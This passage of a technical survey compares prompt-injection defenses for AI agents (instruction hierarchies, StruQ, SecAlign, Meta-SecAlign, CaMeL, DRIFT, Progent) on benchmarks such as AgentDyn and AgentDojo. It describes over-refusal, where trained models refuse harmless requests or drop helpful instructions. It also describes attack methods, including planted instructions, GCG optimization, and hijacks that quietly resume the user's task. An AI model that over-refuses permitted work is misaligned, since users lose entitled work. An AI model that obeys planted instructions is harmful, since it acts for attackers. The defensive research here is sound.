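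"The Instruction Hierarchy" tested its method on GPT-3.5 Turbo against a version trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attack improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack left out of the training. Scores on general language tests were comparable. Over-refusal, in which a model refuses or ignores harmless requests, got noticeably worse on two tests. One consists of simple questions about the system message, such as whether the chatbot has a browser, and the other consists of harmless requests worded like attacks. None of the over-refusal tests put a helpful instruction in a tool result, where the training was strictest.

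### A ranking that no software enforces

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, state the rule formally. They use four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Let *C*<sub>*i*</sub> be the set of responses that the *i*-th ranked source accepts, and let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the set of all responses. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \varnothing \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

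An instruction counts if at least one response satisfies it along with everything ranked above it. Otherwise, the model should ignore it.

No software computes these sets when the agent runs. Training on a hierarchy makes a model more likely to produce acceptable responses, but it doesn't add an outside check on the model's calls, as CaMeL and Fides do. If an injection gets the model to output the call that forwards Bob's mail, the call runs.

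Read literally, the formula would also let the attacker's instruction count in Bob's case. One response can both summarize his mail, as he asked, and forward it to the attacker, so the intersection is not empty. The instruction is excluded only if a higher-ranked message forbids actions that Bob didn't request, or if the model gives instructions in tool results no authority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines prompt injection to include cases where a model wrongly treats untrusted content as an active instruction, even if that content doesn't override anything.

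### StruQ and separate channels

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives data no authority at all. Its system has separate channels for the prompt and the data, and only the prompt may contain instructions. A program called the front end joins the two with reserved delimiters and deletes any copy of a delimiter from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing a delimiter from the middle of another could leave a complete one behind. This prevents an attacker from using delimiters to close the data section and open a fake prompt.

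This resembles a parameterised database query, but the strict separation ends at the model's input, so the model has to be trained to tell the prompt from the data. Chen and colleagues started from a standard set of instructions with correct answers and left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they took each example that included data and added an instruction from another example to that data. They put a fake answer before some of the added instructions to suggest that the first task was already finished. The correct answer was still the answer to the prompt.

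Two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, were trained this way. Their ordinary capability was measured with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model. Llama's win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6%, and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%. In the security test, an order to print "Hacked!" was planted in the data of 208 requests. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. A gradient-based attack called GCG uses the model's internal calculations to search for an effective string of characters. Its success rate fell from 97% to 58% against Llama and from 99% to 56% against Mistral.

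### SecAlign and preference training

StruQ's training makes the correct answer more likely but doesn't directly make the attacker's answer less likely. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and answers of *L* tokens, there are *V*<sup>*L*</sup> possible answers, so raising the probability of one may barely affect another. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore showed the model both the correct answer and the attacker's.

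In their example, the prompt asks for a Python function, and the data read "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred answer, *y*<sub>*w*</sub>, is the function. The rejected answer, *y*<sub>*l*</sub>, is that dinosaurs are extinct. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

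Here *x* is the input with the injection, *π*<sub>*θ*</sub> gives probabilities under the model in training, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> gives them under a frozen copy of the original. The constant *β* sets the scale, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for *y*<sub>*w*</sub> over *y*<sub>*l*</sub> grows relative to the frozen copy's. Comparing the two also limits how much the model changes in other respects.

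On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest optimized attack succeeded in 97% of cases without a defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Neither model's AlpacaEval score fell with SecAlign. But these tests used single requests without tools, and the result did not hold for agents.

### Why the first version failed on agent tasks

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested it on AgentDojo. With no attack present, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, or from 58 tasks to 6.

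SecAlign's training data always placed the injection at the end of the input, so the model could succeed in training by ignoring whatever instruction came last. In an AgentDojo task, the system message comes first and the user's request comes last, so a model trained this way returned an empty answer when the user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

Meta-SecAlign changes SecAlign's training in two ways. It places about half of the injections before the data instead of after it. It also takes both the preferred and the rejected answers from the original model instead of an older one, so training doesn't push the model toward another model's style. The preferred answer responds to the clean request, and the rejected answer responds to the injected instruction alone. Either change alone left benign utility at 15.5%, but together they raised it to 84.5%.

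The method had similar effects on attack success in other models, though not on utility:

| Model | Benign utility, before | Benign utility, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 84.5% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.7% | 54.6% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 42.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 87.6% | 26.7% | 2.2% |

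Three of the four models lost only one or two of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The fourth, Llama-3.3-70B, made a large gain because the training happened to fix two faults in the original model, which often produced no usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop. Chen and colleagues could not determine why the training fixed these faults, and the gain doesn't mean that the defense generally improves agents. On WASP, a test of web browsing, the same model completed 22 of 37 tasks with the defense and 23 without it.

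In all these AgentDojo runs, the agent's software repeated the user's request after the tool output, which by itself helps against injections. Without this reminder, attacks on the defended Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in 2.3% of cases, compared with 23.0% for the original model. These attacks all used fixed wording. When Chen and colleagues used GCG to optimize the wording of the instruction to print "Hacked!" against the defended model, the attack succeeded in 47.1% of cases.

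The training can also help when a user wants the model to treat an instruction as plain text. Chen and colleagues asked the original and defended versions of Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite 804 commands more concisely without carrying them out. The original paraphrased 19.8% of them correctly, and the defended version paraphrased 78.9% correctly.

A loss of one or two tasks is much smaller than the 23 to 34 points that Fides lost with its policies. But the comparison is skewed in the trained models' favor, because only six AgentDojo tasks give the agent new instructions in outside text. Chen and colleagues say that their method does not protect an agent that must decide for itself which part of its input to follow. *AgentDyn* tests this situation and includes Meta-SecAlign among its defenses.

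### Over-refusal in OpenAI's newer training

A model can do well in hierarchy training by refusing everything that resembles a conflict. If the model is penalized for revealing the password in every example that mentions one, it can learn to refuse whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks, partly to prevent this.

Each task has a simple higher-ranked instruction, such as to include a certain word or keep a PIN secret. During training, an attacking model writes the lower-ranked message and revises it several times against the current version of the model being trained. A short program checks whether the answer obeys the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as one about a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and refusing these counts as a failure.

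Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small 2025 model, with and without the harmless requests. Leaving them out raised average resistance to attack from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the average score on over-refusal tests, where higher is better, fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and a measure of helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Trained on all the tasks, the model averaged 94.1% across 16 tests of resistance, up from 84.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, resistance rose from 44% to 100%, though that test uses fixed attacks. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions changed by no more than a point. The model did worse in ordinary conversation, where it won 66% of comparisons against o1, down from 71%, and a measure of how well users like the style of its answers fell from 46% to 40%.

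Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Having the same model review its answers for violations reduced this to 7.1%. An attacking model trained against the new version became steadily more successful. OpenAI has since scaled up this kind of training. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), the company used an automated attacker to make GPT-5.6 more resistant, but has so far done less training on attacks that unfold over several turns.

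*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports over-refusal as a side effect, here with a five-level hierarchy. It examines a change to the model that tags each token's internal representation with its source. This change mainly shifted how readily the model refused and did less to help it resolve conflicts correctly. A model can therefore look better at ranking sources than it is because it refuses more often.

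These over-refusal tests provide little evidence about agents. They check, for example, whether a model reveals a PIN when it is allowed to, which is a different skill from following a useful step on a web page. Even tests that include tools may not let the model use them. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an earlier test of instruction hierarchies, supplies the tool calls and results in advance.

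### When a web page says "log in first"

Suppose Bob asks his agent to buy a train ticket, and the checkout page displays "log in first". Under Wallace and colleagues' training rule, the agent should act as if that sentence weren't there. It would press the payment button without logging in, and the purchase would fail.

The model might still log in if the page also showed an error message, because a fact can lead to the same action as an instruction. As with isolation, though, an attacker can plant false facts.

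Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful guidance models ignore after such training in *Identify, Classify, Act*. They put helpful and harmful instructions into emails, software documentation, medical guidance and encyclopedia-style texts, and counted how often models followed the helpful ones and rejected the harmful ones. EDIC is their own method. ReasAlign, an earlier method, trains the model to reason about injections before it answers.

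| Defensive training | Llama-3.1-8B: helpful followed | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful rejected | Qwen3-4B: helpful followed | Qwen3-4B: harmful rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 74.9% | 72.5% | 67.2% |
| StruQ | 62.4% | 85.4% | 53.3% | 76.5% |
| SecAlign | 67.5% | 88.6% | 56.9% | 81.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 68.1% | 91.9% | not tested | not tested |
| ReasAlign | 87.3% | 93.1% | 77.6% | 83.5% |
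| EDIC | 91.7% | 92.8% | 89.5% | 91.2% |

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign made models follow fewer helpful instructions, lowering the share by 16 to 23 percentage points, and the AlpacaEval scores had not shown this loss. The trained models still followed more than half of the helpful instructions, although they had been trained to follow no instructions in data. The training examples may explain this, since they mostly inserted an unrelated request, such as a question about yoga in a recipe task, so the models were never trained on steps that the user's own task required.

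EDIC trains a model to find each instruction in the data, label it helpful or harmful, and follow only the helpful ones. A second model judges which instructions the first model followed. Training rewards the first model for each helpful instruction it followed and penalizes it for each harmful one. The most important examples contain both kinds in the same document, so the model can't score well by following every instruction or refusing them all.

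Shi, Li and colleagues argue that existing defenses stop models from following helpful instructions because they treat all outside instructions as threats. They include ReasAlign in this criticism, but in their own results it followed slightly more helpful instructions than the untrained models did. Reasoning before answering may therefore also account for part of EDIC's advantage.

Their test also makes the judgment easier than it would be on a real checkout page. The harmful instructions begin with phrases such as those telling the agent to ignore previous instructions, and EDIC learned from examples made the same way. An attacker who knew that the agent follows helpful steps would write "log in first" and link to a copy of the login page. The agent would then have to judge whether the link is genuine, perhaps with only the attacker's page as evidence, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's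 refund example.

Large commercial models from 2025 may already judge instructions partly by how harmful they seem. In Chen and colleagues' tests for *Meta-SecAlign*, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. Without attacks, the models completed 80.4% and 92.8% of their tasks, respectively. But on SEP, which plants a harmless, unrelated instruction in each of about 9,000 requests, at least one of six wordings succeeded in 52.6% of cases against GPT-5 and 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The companies may run other defenses around these models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training. If the models do judge by apparent harm, they will follow more helpful instructions than strictly ranked models would, but they will also follow an attacker's request if it looks harmless.

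## Results on tasks that contain helpful third-party instructions

Shi, Li and colleagues measured how often models follow helpful instructions contained in a single document. In practice, agents encounter such instructions partway through a task, often on a website where they must comply before they can continue. *AgentDyn*, a benchmark released by Hao Li and five colleagues in February 2026, tests defended agents on such tasks.

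The benchmark has 60 user tasks, 20 each in shopping, daily life and managing code on GitHub. Pairing them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. Every user task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and to read at least one helpful instruction from a third party. An average task takes 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, with 33 tools to choose from, compared with 3.5 steps, 1.4 applications and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

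AgentDyn's simulated websites and inboxes also react to the agent, whereas AgentDojo's have fixed contents. For example, if the agent fills in a form to request an invoice in AgentDyn, a new email arrives with the invoice attached. AgentDyn also lets attackers write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an advertising banner. In AgentDojo, an injection can appear in the main text of Dora's own website, where a defense can't distinguish it from text Dora wrote.

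### One task, step by step

*HARDE* (2026), a paper on a monitoring defense, quotes the user's request from one of the GitHub tasks. The user has added new files to a folder about linear algebra and asks the agent to upload them so that the online repository matches. The agent lists the folder's contents and reads the files. In the attack case, one file also contains an instruction to invite an outside address to the repository before doing anything else.

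The agent then has to push the files, which means uploading them to GitHub. AgentDyn's GitHub scenarios include a push that fails because the online copy has changed in the meantime. The error message contains instructions to either pull first, which downloads those changes, or force the push, which overwrites them. If this happens here, the agent should pull and then push again, even though the user mentioned neither a conflict nor a pull. It also has to choose well, because forcing the push could destroy a colleague's work.

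The error message and the planted line both arrive in tool results, and both contain instructions for a step that the user didn't request. To finish the task safely, the agent has to act on the error message and ignore the planted line.

Many other scenarios involve a one-time password. For instance, when the agent tries to pay more than $500, the bank replies that it has emailed a code to verify the account. The agent has to find the code in the inbox and use it to approve the payment. In other scenarios, it has to click an invitation link, fill in a web form or do what a friend has asked by email. One such email contains a request for the user, Emma, to buy a light bulb for a friend, along with the friend's username and password so that she can pay from the friend's account. The request is legitimate in the benchmark but would look suspicious in a real inbox.

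### Scores with GPT-4o

The table shows benign utility in percent. PromptGuard 2, PIGuard and ProtectAI are detectors that scan tool results for injections. The other defenses limit what the agent may do.

| Defense | Tasks completed (of 60) | Overall | Shopping | GitHub | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 53.33 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36 | 60.00 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| DRIFT | 18 | 30.00 | 15 | 40 | 35 |
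| PIGuard | 6 | 10.00 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Tool filter | 5 | 8.33 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Progent | 4 | 6.67 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ProtectAI | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 points, and a 95% confidence interval around a score near 50% extends about 13 points either way. The difference between the tool filter and Progent is therefore not meaningful, and PromptGuard 2's lead over the undefended agent is probably due to chance. The losses with DRIFT, Progent, the tool filter and CaMeL are too large to be due to chance.

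### Why each defense fails

A request to buy something doesn't indicate that the agent will need to read email, so the tool filter tends to remove the email tool, and the agent can't get the emailed code. In the GitHub task, the filter might keep the tool for pushing and remove the one for pulling. A more capable model doesn't fix this, since the request contains no clue that the removed tool will be needed. With GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, the filtered agent completed no tasks.

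CaMeL fails because its program has no step for the instruction. It completed no tasks with any of the 12 models, and failing all 720 runs rules out bad luck. But a program could in principle check whether a push has failed, then pull and try again if it has. The result therefore applies only to CaMeL's planner without the kind of preparation that helped Foerster and colleagues' computer-use agent.

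Progent's scores by suite fit the explanation that its permission errors build up over long tasks. With Progent, GPT-4o completed 15% of the GitHub tasks, which average 6.3 steps, but none of the shopping tasks, which average 9.3 steps.

DRIFT loses less because the agent can make unplanned calls that only read data, such as opening the inbox to look for a code. A model must first approve unplanned calls that change something, such as submitting the code. DRIFT's masking step may also remove some helpful instructions.

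ProtectAI and PIGuard don't restrict tools, but they often flag helpful instructions as attacks. PromptGuard 2 avoids this when no attacker is present, but whenever it detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including any information the agent needs.

Meta SecAlign 70B, the defensively trained version of Llama-3.3-70B, completed 55.00% of the tasks, compared with 10.00% for the original model, so it still acts on many helpful instructions. On AgentDojo, the training happened to repair faults in how the original model calls tools, and the same repair probably explains much of the gain here. Measuring how many tasks the defense causes the model to fail would require a version of Llama with those faults repaired but without the defensive training.

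The smaller Meta SecAlign 8B completed only 5.00% of the tasks. Another defensively trained model of the same size reached 10.00% in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026). Models this small seem to fail most of the tasks for reasons unrelated to any defense.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but models from 2025 show the same general pattern. The table again gives benign utility in percent.

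| Model | No defense | DRIFT | Progent | Tool filter | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.67 | 28.33 | 16.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.00 | 10.00 | 23.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.67 | 1.67 | 15.00 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.67 | 36.67 | 25.00 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.33 | 36.67 | 8.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Progent does somewhat better with most of these models than with GPT-4o, which suggests that part of its loss comes from poorly written rules. DRIFT's results are harder to explain. GPT-5.1 completed 37 tasks without DRIFT and one with it, while Qwen3 235B completed eight more with it than without. A limit built into DRIFT's design should affect all models in roughly the same way, so it may be that some models handle its prompts badly and that Qwen3 benefits from having to write a plan first.

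*Kaer* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on Cintra, a benchmark for multi-agent systems. ControlValve, one of the defenses it compares, fixes in advance which agents may call which others and adds rules about those calls. The rules reject agents and instructions that become necessary only while the task is running, and ControlValve completed more tasks without these rules.

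An agent that is allowed to replan can still fail to notice that its plan is wrong. *Kaer* proposes a system that replans only when a subtask fails. In one task about customer complaints, the system's first plan left out some of the data it needed, but every subtask reported success, so it never replanned. When there was no attack, about a third of its wrong results came from runs in which every subtask had reported success. AgentDyn's tasks are easier in this respect, because a message such as "verify your account first" shows the agent that its plan has to change.

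### Whether the test is fair

Every AgentDyn task requires replanning by design, so CaMeL's 0% applies only to that kind of task. It doesn't mean that a CaMeL user would get no work done.

The designers also found that agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation when something unexpected happened, such as a request for a code, so they added the instruction "Complete all tasks automatically without requesting user confirmation." This lets undefended agents finish more tasks, but it also removes the option, which DRIFT and Progent offer, of asking a person before doing something outside the plan.

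A bank sends a one-time password to check that the account holder approves a payment. An agent that fetches the password from the inbox and enters it completes the AgentDyn task, but the account holder has not approved the payment. Some users would prefer the agent to stop instead, which AgentDyn counts as a failure.

Three of AgentDyn's six authors also built DRIFT and PIGuard. PIGuard did badly and DRIFT lost 23 points, which is some evidence that the tasks don't favor these defenses, although DRIFT still has the highest GPT-4o score of the four defenses that restrict tools or plans.

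CaMeL's result also depends on its setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of tool results in their tests, and these are harder to write in advance for AgentDyn's HTML web pages than for AgentDojo's plain text. CaMeL needs policies for each set of tools as well, which is why Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests. AgentDyn ran the defenses from their official code, but new tools require new descriptions and policies, and mistakes in these could make CaMeL fail a task it might otherwise complete.

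### An independent rerun

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, reran AgentDyn at LMU Munich with GPT-4o-mini, which the original study also tested, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer open model. They also gave the agents the benchmark's 28 attacker goals as ordinary user requests. AgentDyn's designers had kept these goals simple so that agents could carry them out.

| Defense | Original, GPT-4o-mini (of 60) | Rerun, GPT-4o-mini (of 60) | Rerun, Qwen3.5 (of 60) | Simple requests, GPT-4o-mini (of 28) | Simple requests, Qwen3.5 (of 28) |
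|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 27 | 41 | 28 | 27 |
| DRIFT | 11 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Tool filter | 4 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Progent | 4 | 3 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the two studies' scores never differ by more than two tasks, so the original scores are repeatable. However, a rerun on the same tasks can't show whether those tasks are typical of real work.

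The simple requests help explain CaMeL's score of zero. CaMeL completed 13 of the 28 with each model, so it wasn't completely broken in this setup. The undefended agents completed nearly all of the 15 it failed. Some of those 15 may also involve a one-time password or another unexpected step. If most don't, something other than replanning, such as missing return formats, must account for part of CaMeL's loss. The same may be true of DRIFT with Qwen3.5, which failed three quarters of the simple requests.

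The Qwen3.5 results for Progent also call for caution. Attacks succeeded in 510 of 560 cases with Progent, compared with 180 without any defense. Progent's rules can only block calls, so an increase this large suggests a fault in the setup.

Agents kept more of their utility under defenses that let them read outside text. With ROPE, which checks sensitive values against verified sources, GPT-4o-mini completed 18 tasks and Qwen3.5 completed 27, about two thirds as many as the undefended agents. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that uses written rules to spot injections and reports 48.3% benign utility on AgentDyn. In the Munich rerun, GPT-4o-mini completed 23 tasks with this monitor and Qwen3.5 completed 27. Unlike CaMeL, neither defense prevents outside text from determining which action the agent takes.

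*Evolution Under Fire* also presents its own defense. A search program repeatedly rewrote the software around the agent, tested each version and kept those that preserved utility. The chosen version completed 28 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, one more than the undefended agent, while 3.0% of attacks succeeded. But the search used AgentDyn's tasks, so it may have found rules that suit those 60 tasks and few others. The same version completed 39 tasks with Qwen3.5, which shows that it works with another model but not whether it works on other tasks. On another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, a separate search lowered the agent's helpfulness score from 54.8% to 48.3%.

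### AgentPI

AgentPI is the benchmark from Wang and colleagues' survey of defenses. In most of its tasks, outside text only supplies a value or selects a branch. The benchmark has 200 cases, ten for each of five task types in each of four settings (banking, travel, office work and Slack). All the results come from GPT-4o-mini.

The eight defenses tested include the tool filter and Progent but not CaMeL. Four of them only change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request or marking where outside text begins. These four reduced utility only slightly but gave little protection. Progent's utility was under 30%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals, in which the defense blocks a legitimate step because it resembles an attack.

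Progent's low score on AgentPI probably has more to do with the choice of model than with unforeseen instructions, which appear in too few tasks to explain it. On AgentDojo, Progent lost utility with GPT-4o-mini but not with GPT-4o. Running AgentPI with a stronger model would show how much of the loss comes from Progent's design.

Progent and MELON, which checks whether a proposed call follows from the user's request, stopped almost all attacks that called for a different tool or abused delegated authority. Attacks that planted a false amount, condition or calculation succeeded much more often, because the resulting call looked like the one the user asked for. Wang and colleagues describe the improvement over an undefended agent as insignificant, although the attack success rate in their summary seems to be under 50% with these defenses and over 70% without.

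The lack of a CaMeL result on AgentPI is unfortunate, because AgentPI's tasks suit a program written in advance much better than AgentDyn's do. Such a program can take an amount from a bank record or choose between two branches. Testing CaMeL on these tasks would show how much performance it loses when it doesn't need to handle new instructions.

### How common such tasks are

According to published counts, 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks (about 6%) require dynamic planning, and about a fifth are data dependent. The counts differ partly because a data-dependent task may need only a branch that a program can include in advance. The 6% figure is therefore more relevant to a defense like CaMeL, and the one-fifth figure to a planner that sees no results at all. Debenedetti and colleagues describe their tasks as realistic but wrote them for a benchmark, so neither figure shows how often such tasks come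 up in real use.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues predict little loss for an email and calendar assistant because, in their view, it should not be receiving new instructions from untrusted data. This is partly a judgment about how people should use an assistant. In AgentDyn's daily-life suite, one email asks Emma to share a meeting summary with a colleague and schedule another event. Many people would want an assistant to do this, even though the instructions come from someone else.

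*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that general-purpose agents often need to replan. For example, a programming agent must rerun the tests after changing code, often several times. A program could include a loop for this, but the agent's next change depends on which test failed and why. Ma and colleagues also argue that users typically leave details or whole decisions to the agent. None of these works supports its view with a count of real requests.

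The total loss can still be estimated for different assumptions. Let *p* be the share of a user's tasks that depend on an unforeseen outside instruction. If *u*<sub>static</sub> is benign utility on the other tasks and *u*<sub>dynamic</sub> is benign utility on these, then overall utility is

$$U = (1-p)\,u_{\text{static}} + p\,u_{\text{dynamic}}$$

The table applies this to GPT-4o, using AgentDojo scores from Li and colleagues' comparison of DRIFT and Progent for the static tasks and AgentDyn's scores for the dynamic ones. All three values of *p* are assumed. The last row is a hypothetical best case for a system like CaMeL, in which it loses nothing on static tasks and completes no dynamic ones.

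| Agent | Static tasks | Dynamic tasks | Overall, assumed *p* = 6% | Overall, assumed *p* = 20% | Overall, assumed *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.9% | 53.3% | 69.8% | 67.4% | 62.1% |
| DRIFT | 71.6% | 30.0% | 69.1% | 63.3% | 50.8% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 6.7% | 72.1% | 62.4% | 41.5% |
| Fixed program, best case | 70.9% (assumed) | 0% | 66.6% | 56.7% | 35.4% |

At *p* = 6%, even the fixed program loses only about 3 points, which fits Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' expectation for email assistants. At 50%, it loses 27 points and completes little more than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Progent outperforms the undefended agent when *p* is below about 10%, but this result depends on Progent's 5-point lead on AgentDojo, which may be due to chance.

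These estimates combine two benchmarks that differ in task length as well as in helpful instructions. AgentDyn's tasks are longer, and length alone makes a task harder. In its attack runs, undefended GPT-4o completed every task that took two steps but only 23.6% of those that took more than ten. Progent's completion rate might therefore fall less than the table suggests on short tasks with one unforeseen instruction.

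The value of *p* also depends on how well developers have prepared the agent. Once a developer knows that a shop always sends a one-time password, they can add that step to the planner's instructions or build it into the payment tool. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDyn's 60 requests and classed 18 as fully specified, 30 as leaving details to outside text, and 12 as leaving the action open. In many of the other 48, the unexpected step is probably routine, such as entering a code or resolving a conflict, and a developer could plan for it. The 12 open requests are harder to prepare for because the user has left the choice of action to whoever wrote the text.

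## Results under attack, and the cost in time and tokens

Even when a defense stops an injection, the agent may abandon the user's task. Defenses also use extra time and computing power, and some use many times as much as an undefended agent.

### How an attack lowers utility

Attacks reduce task completion most directly by diverting the agent, which works on the attacker's goal and never finishes the user's. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an undefended agent with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn. In the daily-life suite, 80.00% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 26.50% of user tasks, down from 40.00% without an attack. In the shopping suite, only 28.89% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 35.00% of user tasks with or without an attack.

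A successful attack does not always have this effect. Undefended GPT-4o completed 53.33% of *AgentDyn*'s tasks without an attack and 55.52% with one, although 37.80% of the attacks succeeded. The small rise is probably due to chance, since the figure without an attack comes from only 60 runs. Utility probably held up because the planted instructions include returning to the user's task afterwards, so the user of a hijacked agent may not notice anything wrong.

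A defense can also discard information that the task needs. With the PromptGuard 2 detector, GPT-4o's utility (the share of tasks it completed) fell from 60.00% to 20.80% under attack. The detector discards whole tool results, so a line planted in an advertisement can keep the agent from seeing an entire web page. Under the same attacks, utility was 34.7 percentage points lower with PromptGuard 2 than with no defense, while attack success was only 10.7 points lower.

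Agents complete more tasks when a defense removes less text. Ma and colleagues set the same detector to delete only the sentences it flags. GPT-4o-mini's utility under attack on AgentDyn then fell only from 41.7% to 37.3%, but 45.9% of attacks succeeded, not much below the 51.1% without a defense. DRIFT, which masks suspicious passages and also restricts tool calls, lowered GPT-4o's utility under attack from 30.00% to 27.09%. The loss was larger when there was no attack, with DRIFT reducing the share of tasks completed by 23 percentage points.

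Finally, the run may stop before the task is done. ActGuard checks each tool call before it runs, masks any passage that a second model classifies as an injection, and has the agent choose its action again. When Wang and colleagues planted many copies of the same instruction, attacks did not succeed more often, but the repeated checks made some runs reach the benchmark's limit on attempts.

Utility can therefore fall steeply even when almost every attack fails. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo with MELON, a defense that checks proposed tool calls. In one test, only 0.23% of attacks succeeded, but utility was 21.43%, compared with 54.35% without an attack. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working might therefore still achieve that goal.

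CaMeL is less exposed to this kind of disruption because it writes its program before reading any untrusted text. In the same tests, it completed 38.04% of tasks without an attack and an average of 42.52% under attack. Tasks paired with more injections count more heavily in the second figure, so the increase doesn't mean that attacks help.

### Why the two rates belong together

On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL also completed no user tasks, so its scores were the same as those of an agent that takes no actions.

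The most useful figure would be the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack fails. Published averages don't give this share directly, but they limit it. If *u* is utility under attack and *a* is the attack success rate, this share, *s*, must satisfy

$$\max(0, u-a) \leq s \leq \min(u, 1-a)$$

The lower limit assumes that as many successful attacks as possible occurred in runs that also completed the user's task, and the upper limit assumes that as few as possible did. The table shows these limits for AgentDyn's results with GPT-4o, except in the last row, because Meta SecAlign is itself a trained version of Llama-3.3-70B.

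| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Task done and attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% | 17.7–55.5% |
| User's request repeated | 63.33% | 56.13% | 31.17% | 25.0–56.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% | 0–20.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% | 26.3–27.1% |
| Progent | 6.67% | 5.83% | 1.69% | 4.1–5.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.33% | 4.91% | 4.22% | 0.7–4.9% |
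| PIGuard | 10.00% | 1.46% | 1.67% | 0–1.5% |
| ProtectAI | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% | 0–0.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.00% | 53.35% | 8.98% | 44.4–53.4% |

Under attack, the undefended agent completes about twice as many tasks as DRIFT, but its lead may be much smaller if hijacked runs are excluded. If hijacked runs completed the user's task as often as other runs, the undefended agent would complete the task without being hijacked in about 35% of all cases, compared with 26% to 27% for DRIFT. Even the highest possible share for PromptGuard 2 is lower than DRIFT's, although PromptGuard 2 completes twice as many tasks as DRIFT when there is no attack.

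These figures describe a world in which every run contains an injection. For an agent that rarely meets one, benign utility matters much more.

### What the lost work buys with newer models

Many models newer than GPT-4o resist the standard attacks without any added defense. In *AgentDyn*, the fixed attack succeeded in 37.80% of cases against GPT-4o, but among three models from 2025 it succeeded in 0.4% against GPT-5-mini, 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% against GPT-5.1. Attacks written by hand for the benchmark's scenarios raised these three rates only to 2.1%, 3.0% and 5.6%.

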